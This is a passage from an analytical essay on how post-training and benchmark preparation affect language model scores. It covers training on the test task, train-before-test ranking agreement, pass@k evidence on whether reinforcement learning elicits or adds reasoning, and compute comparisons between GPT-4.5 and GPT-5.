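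However, the base models scored badly because their answers rarely contained the analysis required, not because answer extraction failed. People read the answers, and both base models returned text for every question in the reworded run. The Ministral base model left 22 answers blank in the original run, but excluding every question that any model left blank raised the base models' scores only to 2.9%.

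The base models also had shorter output limits, the instructions varied between models, and no prompt included worked examples. The graders could see the models' names. Foster and colleagues conclude both that post-training makes existing linguistic knowledge usable and that it adds new competencies piecemeal, but these two claims need separate evidence. Giving the base models a few worked answers first, and the same output limit as the other models, would help decide between them. If the base models then scored near 40%, elicitation would explain most of the gap.

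### Why newer base models look better

Differences in preparation also exist among base models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, the test of school arithmetic. They fitted

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches cₑ, then rises in a straight line with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute.

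Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose that date because developers had begun to describe pretraining practices that prepare models for benchmark tasks. Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7, for example, included instruction data in pretraining. They call this training on the test task, as distinct from training on the test questions. At equal compute, newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.

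Then they fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and the difference between the groups shrank to half a point on both tests. Compute then explained more of the variation, with R² rising from 0.943 to 0.989 on MMLU and from 0.901 to 0.958 on GSM8K.

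An experiment on the older models reproduced the original gap. Copies fine-tuned on the same data led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both cut the lead to 0.6 points on each test.

Changing the question format could create or remove the newer models' lead without any training at all. The table gives the size of θ in percentage points, without its sign where it is close to zero:

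| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The most likely explanation is that newer models had become better at answering lettered questions. If they had just known more, they should have led under cloze scoring as well. Memorising the test questions should not have given them a special advantage on ARC and HellaSwag once the options had letters.

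This helps explain why the four base models compared earlier, from OPT-66B to Yi-6B, differed far more on MMLU than on HellaSwag. The standard HellaSwag test uses cloze scoring, whereas MMLU lists the options. Part of the apparent difference in knowledge may therefore have been a difference in handling the format.

The adjustment worked less well on some of the six benchmarks from version 2 of the leaderboard. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out IFEval and reused their fine-tuned models on the other five:

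| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The remaining leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH were statistically significant. The MMLU-Pro lead may have persisted partly because most fine-tuning questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten, so the models had little practice with letters after D. Cutting MMLU-Pro to four options reduced the lead after fine-tuning to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. The rest could reflect real differences in ability that a modest amount of practice can't remove.

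### Format changes the compute direction too

These results complicate the projection method, which takes the compute direction from base models. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near chance until about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about a twentieth of the compute. A straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variance in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after.

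The small models must have had some relevant knowledge that multiple-choice scoring did not detect. An analyst who estimates the compute direction from such models will find a slope of almost zero on MMLU and then a sudden steep rise, both partly caused by the format. Cloze scoring gives smoother curves and would be a better choice for estimating the compute direction on tests of knowledge.

A paired comparison can also underestimate how much post-training changes a model if the developer mixed instruction data into pretraining, because the base model then already has some of those changes. Comparing an old pair with a new one could then suggest that post-training has become less effective, when developers have only moved part of it into pretraining.

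### Does equal preparation reveal a single dimension?

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the adjustment to 61 base and instruction-tuned models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then tested each one on that benchmark's usual test questions. They tried instruction-tuned models with and without a chat template and kept whichever did better on separate validation questions.

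They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the average share of model pairs ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The eight Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text and differ mainly in size, so benchmarks should rank them in much the same order. The average rank correlation between benchmarks (τ) was only 0.25 for the models as released, but it rose to 0.88 after fine-tuning.

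The principal components changed as well:

| Models | PC1 as released | PC1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 70% | 86% |
| Qwen | 74% | 93% |
| Llama | 69% | 90% |
| Gemma | 58% | 92% |
| Pythia | 61% | 89% |
| Yi | 48% | 67% |

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call the adjusted score matrix essentially rank one, meaning that one number per model nearly determines all its adjusted scores. That number correlates positively with pretraining compute. They suggest that many of the extra dimensions in unadjusted scores reflect how much practice each model has had with each task. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that describing the unadjusted published scores of 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks took two numbers per model, though its models and tests were different.

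The sample includes 24 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, which allow a direct test of whether post-training raises the same dimension. After fine-tuning, the two versions ranked within two places of each other on PC1 in 18 pairs. The base model ranked higher in 17 pairs and the instruction-tuned model in seven. If each order were equally likely and the pairs independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Instruction tuning gave no visible advantage on this dimension once all models had the same preparation, and it may have done slight harm.

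A model's base and instruct versions can rank very differently before this preparation. On NQ-Open, where models write short answers to factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B ranked second as released, and its instruct version ranked 24th, behind the much weaker Pythia-12B. After fine-tuning, they ranked third and fourth. The instruct model probably gave correct answers in a longer form than the scoring rule accepted. Post-training can therefore lower format compliance on one benchmark while raising it on another.

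The results for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, are similar. Perplexity before fine-tuning predicted benchmark rank after fine-tuning well for base models (average τ of 0.78) but much less well for instruction-tuned models (0.51). This is consistent with Burnell and colleagues' finding that tuned models got worse at language modelling. Instruction tuning seems to make models worse at predicting ordinary text without a comparable loss in what they can learn to do on the benchmarks.

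The rank-one result doesn't prove that only one ability exists. The 24 benchmarks included no test of instruction following, and only two required written answers. The selection may also have favoured benchmarks that agree, because it left out five on which many models didn't improve with fine-tuning and one whose unusual prompt apparently made its rankings run opposite to nearly all the others.

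Model size also accounts for much of the agreement. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28. Describing the Yi models, which all had similar compute, still took more than one dimension. Equal preparation makes the effect of scale easier to see, but models of the same size still have different strengths.

### Removing an advantage is not the same as explaining it

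Fine-tuning all models on the same task can close a gap in their scores for two reasons. The weaker models may already have had the ability and lacked only practice with the format, or the fine-tuning may have taught them the ability. The 600,000 mathematics problems used for GSM8K came to about 200 million tokens of worked solutions, enough to teach methods as well as format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to divide the newer models' lead with a causal model. In simplified form, with T for the amount of training on the test task,

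T = f₁(C) + φN + error,

A = f₂(C) + ψN + γT + error.

Being newer can raise accuracy through T or directly, through ψ. Fine-tuning sets T to the same value for all models, so any lead that remains estimates ψ, and the lead that disappears estimates the effect through T. The estimates, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Effect through training on the test task | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
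| Direct effect | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The direct effect on GSM8K is uncertain enough to allow a real advantage of about six points. The statistical model also assumes that fine-tuning brings every language model to the point where more practice stops helping. T covers everything that task data can teach, so the estimates don't separate the effect of learning the format from the effect of learning arithmetic. The change from cloze to multiple-choice scoring is better evidence about format because it involves no training.

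Closing the gap took little training. Three passes through the mathematics data came to about 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2. That much extra pretraining would barely change the model's position along the compute direction.

The choice of fine-tuning data can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples and found that its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 percentage points. They proposed an alternative that needs only one labelled example:

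1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, so that it learns the expected form.
2. Let it answer each test problem several times, and reward the answer it gives most often. The correct answers play no part in this step.

With this method, switching the labelled example changed accuracy by less than one point. To check whether the models were just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well.

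Models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for reasoning had a reported average lead of 27 points over the base model. The lead nearly vanished once every model had gone through the procedure. Only the model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its much stronger R1 stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning. But their procedure is a form of post-training, so they are comparing a base model given one round of reinforcement learning with tuned models given an additional round. The vanishing gap shows that the first round brings most of the available gain. Part of that gain could still be better reasoning, but Qwen models are poorly suited to testing this because MATH problems leaked into their pretraining data.

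### Worked examples as a gentler control

Examples in the prompt show a model what to do without changing its parameters, so they can't teach it nearly as much as fine-tuning can. If a base model with examples matches a tuned model without them, fine-tuning more plausibly elicited abilities the base model already had than taught it new ones.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt repeated their tests of the released models with five examples in each prompt. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 without examples, 0.61 with them and 0.76 after fine-tuning. For NQ-Open, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.44 with examples and to 0.74 with fine-tuning. In both cases, the examples produced about 40% of the improvement that fine-tuning did. The rest may come from format that models can't pick up from five examples, or from learning something other than format.

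In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared base and tuned models task by task. They instruction-tuned 90 models themselves, starting from base models in the Llama 2 and Mistral families, so they knew which tasks each tuned model had practised. The training mixture drew on 37 language tasks, and the tests included practised and new ones. For tasks scored by accuracy, they measured similarity in meaning instead of exact match, so a correct answer in different words could still count.

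Without examples, the base models scored close to chance. With examples from a task's training set, their scores across tasks correlated significantly with those of the tuned models, which received no examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained models to write their own worked examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. This separates understanding a task from carrying it out, because the tuned model shows what the task requires and the base model has to do it. The correlation held here too, though the tasks in the tuning mixture also influenced the results.

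Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits which tasks a tuned model can solve, just as it does for a base model. The correlation between tuned and base models' scores fits that view but cannot establish it, because some tasks are easier than others for almost any model, which alone would produce a positive correlation. The correlation would also be just as strong if the tuned models were better by the same amount on every task. The researchers avoid comparing the scores directly because tuned models see far more task data than a prompt can hold. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the gain the examples in a prompt can reproduce.

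### Questions that draw on several abilities

An alternative to equalising preparation is to try to separate the abilities that each question tests. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) does this with answers from 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Six are the leaderboard benchmarks and ten are safety tests. It uses an item response model like that of Hardy and colleagues, but doesn't assign benchmarks to dimensions in advance.

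The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 labels general reasoning and safety. Both reappeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. The analysis correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark.

Some benchmarks measure something other than their labels suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Its questions require the model to keep track of who did what, so a weak model can look biased because it mixed people up. WildJailbreak combines harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should answer. Scores on the harmful requests reflect safety, while scores on the harmless ones mostly reflect general reasoning.

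These are the correlations for the leaderboard benchmarks. The published safety dimension runs backwards, with safety tests such as HarmBench correlating at about −0.9, so the signs in that column are reversed here:

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| BBH | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| GPQA | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| IFEval | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| MuSR | 0.67 | 0.00 |

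Ai2 counts IFEval as aligned with general reasoning, based on a correlation of 0.72. This doesn't contradict the separate IFEval factor that Hardy and colleagues found, because Ai2's analysis had only two dimensions and no other test of instruction following. IFEval could only align with one of those dimensions or with neither.

IFEval and MATH are also the only two of the six with a statistically significant correlation with safety. They are the only two on which models write their answers, and their scores improve most with post-training. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training, so the "safety" dimension may partly reflect how much post-training a model has had. But the correlations are modest, and developers who invest in safety may also invest in mathematics. Ai2 cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions and that all the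 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Is format compliance an ability in its own right?

Correcting scores for answer format can seem to discard a real improvement. Software that calls a model needs output it can parse, and users gain little from knowledge the model never puts into an answer. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that testing models as released is the right way to judge whether they are ready for use. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, a practice the organisers did not try to ban.

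This argument is convincing for someone choosing a model, provided the test requires the same format as the intended use. But it does not justify counting one skill several times. In the worked example, better readability raised the average of the four benchmarks by 13 points, and the gains were listed under arithmetic, factual knowledge and competition mathematics. If a person will read the answers, a user who needs harder mathematics solved gets no benefit from the part of the gain that came from formatting.

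Exact-match scoring penalises a model for using the wrong format whether or not the prompt specified one. Ignoring a clear request for JSON is a failure to follow an instruction, which is what IFEval tests. But exact match also penalises a model that correctly answers a factual question in a full sentence when the prompt didn't ask for a bare name. A higher exact-match score is therefore not always evidence of better instruction following.

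Testers can separate a model's ability to solve problems from its ability to follow the answer format by publishing the share of readable answers next to the score and having a person or a second model read the answers that the scoring program rejected. The original score still describes the model as a product, and the corrected score comes closer to measuring what the model can solve.

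## Whether reinforcement learning for reasoning raises general ability

Most of the post-trained models compared so far are small open ones whose developers used little compute after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training for most language models. Around September 2024, far more post-training became worthwhile because of new techniques for training reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

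Much of this newer training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers and so can favour better reasoning as well as tidier output. The finding that post-training mainly improves instruction following and format compliance therefore needs retesting. One sign that it may not hold is that MATH scores kept rising at fixed pretraining compute.

### Two views of what the training does

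On the elicitation view, a base model can already solve many problems, but unreliably, and training makes its successful attempts more common. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares this to Formula 1 teams, which start the season with a new chassis and engine and then gain speed through aerodynamics and other adjustments. Its example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average evaluation score rose from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged. On the opposing view, training also adds abilities the base model lacked.

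This dispute over where an ability comes from doesn't settle whether g rises, which depends on how widely the improvement spreads. Benchmarks usually score one answer per question, so training that made a model more reliable on every kind of problem would raise g even if the base model could have solved all of them with enough attempts. Learning a new technique for one kind of algebra would barely change g. The origin of the gains still matters, because if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, pretraining limits how far the gains can go.

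*LIMA* proposed an early version of the elicitation view, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that models learn almost everything in pretraining, so a few examples are enough to teach the right style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of task examples. Style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. Accuracy followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in examples multiplied accuracy by the same factor.

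They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The version trained on LIMA's general chat data scored 14.7% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, and the version trained on arithmetic scored 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the chat-trained model's answers to the same problems 84.4% of the time.

These results contradict the claim that a few examples are enough. They don't show that the later examples added new ability, because training on them could instead have made an existing ability more reliable. The study covered only supervised fine-tuning.

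### Counting successes over many attempts

A language model usually picks each word at random from the probabilities it computes, so repeated attempts at a problem differ. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A problem that the model solves in 2% of samples adds little to pass@1, but its pass@256 is above 99%.

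In an invented benchmark of 100 problems, the base model's probability p of solving a problem is 0.5 for 40 problems, 0.02 for 50 and zero for the other 10. Reinforcement learning raises p to 0.9 on the first 40. Of the 50 problems where p was 0.02, it raises p to 0.2 on 25 and lowers it to 0.0001 on the other 25.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
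| 1 | 21% | 41% |
| 16 | 54% | 64% |
| 64 | 76% | 65% |
| 256 | 90% | 66% |

The trained model scores higher at small k, but the base model scores higher at large k. Supporters of the elicitation view take this crossing to mean that training made the model favor solutions the base model could already produce and lose some rarer ones.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained further using only reinforcement learning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six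 reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. On held-out problems of the same kind, the trained models' pass@1 remained more than 42 points below the base model's pass@256.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning fine-tuned on that stronger model's solutions, stayed above the base model along the whole curve. Post-training can therefore extend what a model solves, at least when a stronger model supplies the solutions, but whether reinforcement learning alone can do this is disputed.

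Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions, because it assigns their words a high average probability. But they analyzed only two competition problems, and an average over a long solution can hide a few decisive steps that the base model would rarely choose.

### Lucky answers

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

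*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. Another language model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks. On this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning beat the base model at every k up to 1,024.

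Their theory explains how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Let correct reasoning lead to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share q of attempts reason correctly, their average reward exceeds the average for all attempts by

(1 − q)(α − β).

Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, as long as some attempts already contain it. If q is zero, training has nothing to reinforce, so the argument is compatible with elicitation.

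Guessing is also unlikely to explain all the crossings. Yue and colleagues found similar crossings in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test. They also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The judge that Wen and colleagues used may also have favoured trained models, because it required complete reasoning and a base model can skip steps in a valid solution.

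### Problems gained and problems lost

Even if the base model scores higher at large k, the trained model may have learned to solve some problems that the base model can't. If training had also raised p to 0.2 on five of the ten impossible problems in the invented benchmark, pass@256 would be 71%, still well below the base model's 90%.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) looked for such gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning typically makes about eight attempts at each training problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of 12.5% per attempt, at which pass@256 is practically 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it can crowd out rarer solutions to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks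 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems became unsolvable. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 256 about 60% of the time. Some of the apparent gains and losses could therefore be sampling noise.

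In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. With no correct solutions in these updates, training only made the failed attempts less likely, which shifts probability to other attempts. The rise could therefore come from trying a wider range of existing approaches, without learning a new one.

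Their final method gives most weight to these unsolved problems. The table compares it with standard reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | New method, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | Standard, pass@256 | New method, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
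| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The new method raised pass@1 without lowering pass@256, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow what a model can solve. But the only sizeable gain in pass@256 was on AIME, where 10 points is three of the 30 problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also states that current methods can destroy solutions the base model had, and describes its remedy as preserving those solutions rather than discovering new ones.

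Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger expansion. Their method addresses a weakness of GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, had a stronger model write solutions, fine-tuned the original model on those solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning on a larger set of problems.

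Across five starting models, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that a small amount of outside help can make previously unproductive problems useful for training. Because the help comes from a stronger model's solutions, the method is partly distillation, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

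### Format first, then reasoning

Short training runs may mostly improve answer format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct both strictly, requiring the correct answer inside a set wrapper, and leniently, requiring only the correct answer. After a short run, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the wrapper rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less.

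They then restarted from the point where progress had apparently stopped and trained for 2,000 more steps. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, so the model no longer lost points for format. The lenient gain is modest evidence of better reasoning. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would give the 11-point gain a standard error of about 6 points if the two samples are independent.

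Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks that activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that grew most were those for arithmetic operators, step boundaries and mathematical formatting. Adding these features to the starting model's activity raised strict accuracy to 19.2%, about as much as the short training run had.

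*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as newly constructed reasoning behaviours. The model could also have had these features already and rarely used them for reasoning, so the finding does not settle the dispute.

In another test, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This fits elicitation, but the problems were easy for the base model, which had a 23.5% success rate on a single attempt. If it can solve nearly every GSM8K problem in 64 attempts, the test had little chance of finding a new ability.

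### Better steps and new strategies

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a middle position, in which training on solvable problems improves existing skills enough to make longer problems solvable. Suppose a solution takes 30 independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. The whole solution succeeds about twice in 100,000 attempts, so pass@256 is only 0.6%. Raising the probability per step to 0.95 brings pass@1 to 21%. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step. If many kinds of task need the same steps, greater reliability would also raise g.

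In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a controlled experiment to test whether reinforcement learning invents strategies. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in an invented notation, so that it could rely less on what it had learned in pretraining. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations and others for the unknown starting value. They used worked solutions to show the model how to reason forwards, backwards, or both on problems of two to five steps, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps.

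All three versions scored about 80% on the short problems before reinforcement learning. On the longer ones, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. The version that had seen both strategies reached at least 95% in all three runs, mainly because it learned which strategy suited each problem. No new strategy appeared. However, the experiment used one small model, and the training method penalised moving far from its starting behaviour, which may have discouraged it from discovering new strategies.

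Results on combining skills are mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

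In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on them but did not reliably combine them. The models did not improve on problems that joined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots, and their accuracy on problems requiring a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. A likely reason for the difference is that more accurate steps help much more with a chain, which mostly requires the model to stay accurate for longer, than with merging two methods, as *OMEGA* required.

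### How little training is enough?

The amount of training needed for a gain provides another test. If an ability is already present, a small change to the model should bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures this by training only m randomly chosen parameters and calculating the share of the full gain that they recover:

recovery(m) = (score with m parameters − base score) / (fully fine-tuned score − base score).

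Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gain, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed a logistic curve, and the pattern also held for reasoning models.

These numbers are tiny for networks with billions of parameters, which supports the explanation that much of the gain is elicitation. But part of the gain in score can come from putting answers in the right format. If half of it did, recovering 50% of the gain would not be evidence either way on whether the model had learned to solve harder problems.

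Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that a model absorbs from its training data. Before learning from each example, the model assigns some probability to the correct answer. The less likely it considered the answer, the more bits it takes to encode: one bit at a probability of 1/2, two at 1/4 and three at 1/8. For n examples, excess description length is

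EDL = total bits for the n answers during first exposure − n × (average bits per new answer after training).

Suppose four answers take 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits as the model learns, for a total of 7, and the finished model needs an average of 1 bit for a new answer, or 4 bits for four. The EDL is the difference, 3 bits. Random answers give an EDL of about zero, because learning them doesn't help the model predict new ones.

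Eliciting an ability the model already has should take few bits of information, since the examples only have to indicate which ability to use. Teaching a new skill should take more, and the information gained per example can rise as the model learns the skill's parts. *Bits That Count* found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

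Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a format causes a separate burst of progress at the start of training, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their formula requires a correct answer to encode for each example, so it suits supervised fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

### Transfer beyond mathematics

If reasoning training raises general ability, the gains should extend to tasks unlike the training problems. Interconnects states that base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics also improve on BBH and logic puzzles, but gives no figures.

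The comparison of two Qwen2.5-32B descendants by Harmon and colleagues allows a rough check. Subtracting the net change for Alibaba's ordinary instruct version from the net change for QwQ-32B, the version with reasoning training, removes the shared base model:

| Category | QwQ's advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maths, written answer | +39.0 |
| Maths, multiple choice | +9.6 |
| Science and technology | +6.5 |
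| Logic | +4.6 |
| Liberal arts | +3.9 |
| Knowledge | +3.4 |
| Language | +2.1 |
| Common sense | +1.9 |
| Culture | −0.6 |

QwQ leads in eight of nine categories. This looks like a modest general gain plus a much larger gain in mathematics, which is the mixed case d = aθ + u with positive a. Instruction tuning alone showed little sign of a general gain.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The two versions may differ in other parts of their post-training, and QwQ may have been trained directly on some of the other subjects. Both models could reason in writing before answering, and reasoning models generally write much more. QwQ wouldn't be able to reason in writing on the leaderboard's multiple-choice tests, so its estimated g could depend on how much a test allows it to write.

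Raghavendra and colleagues found a narrower kind of transfer after supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 8B to answer two-step questions, then put reports of newer events in its prompts. It correctly answered 71% of such questions about those events, compared with 34% for the base model. This shows that the model could reuse a skill on new material, but not that it had improved generally, because the questions had a familiar form.

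A stronger test would be to train one base model on mathematics alone, then compare it with the original on unrelated benchmarks, using the same output limit for both and correcting for format. If the gains across benchmarks were in the same proportions as those from extra pretraining, that would be good evidence of a rise in g.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the compute scale

Heavy use of compute in post-training also makes pretraining compute a poor guide to which frontier model is more capable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute in the final training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If so, GPT-5 also used less pretraining compute, since post-training took up a larger share of a smaller total. GPT-5 still did better on many tasks, including coding and search.

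Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of improved post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. This is a gain of a = 1 on the scale used here, equivalent to multiplying compute by ten.

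This figure, like Ruan and colleagues' conversion into Llama 2 compute, does not show that post-training moved the model in the same direction as pretraining compute does. Epoch AI notes that the saving depends on the benchmark, and a single figure of ten averages over the differences between benchmarks that would reveal another dimension.

A regression of g on pretraining compute can also go wrong. If newer models combine less pretraining with more post-training, they will flatten the estimated slope even if pretraining is as useful as before. A better regression would include post-training compute R separately:

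g = β log C + γ log R + error.

Outside researchers can often only estimate C and R, and it is not always clear what to count. For example, if a large model generates training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute could reasonably count toward the smaller one's total.

Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in about eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected that growth in the training compute of leading models, which had slowed, would probably return to its earlier pace. Even then, pretraining compute alone would be a reliable guide to ability only if developers used similar ratios of post-training to pretraining and similarly effective methods.

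## Single-factor rankings of frontier models

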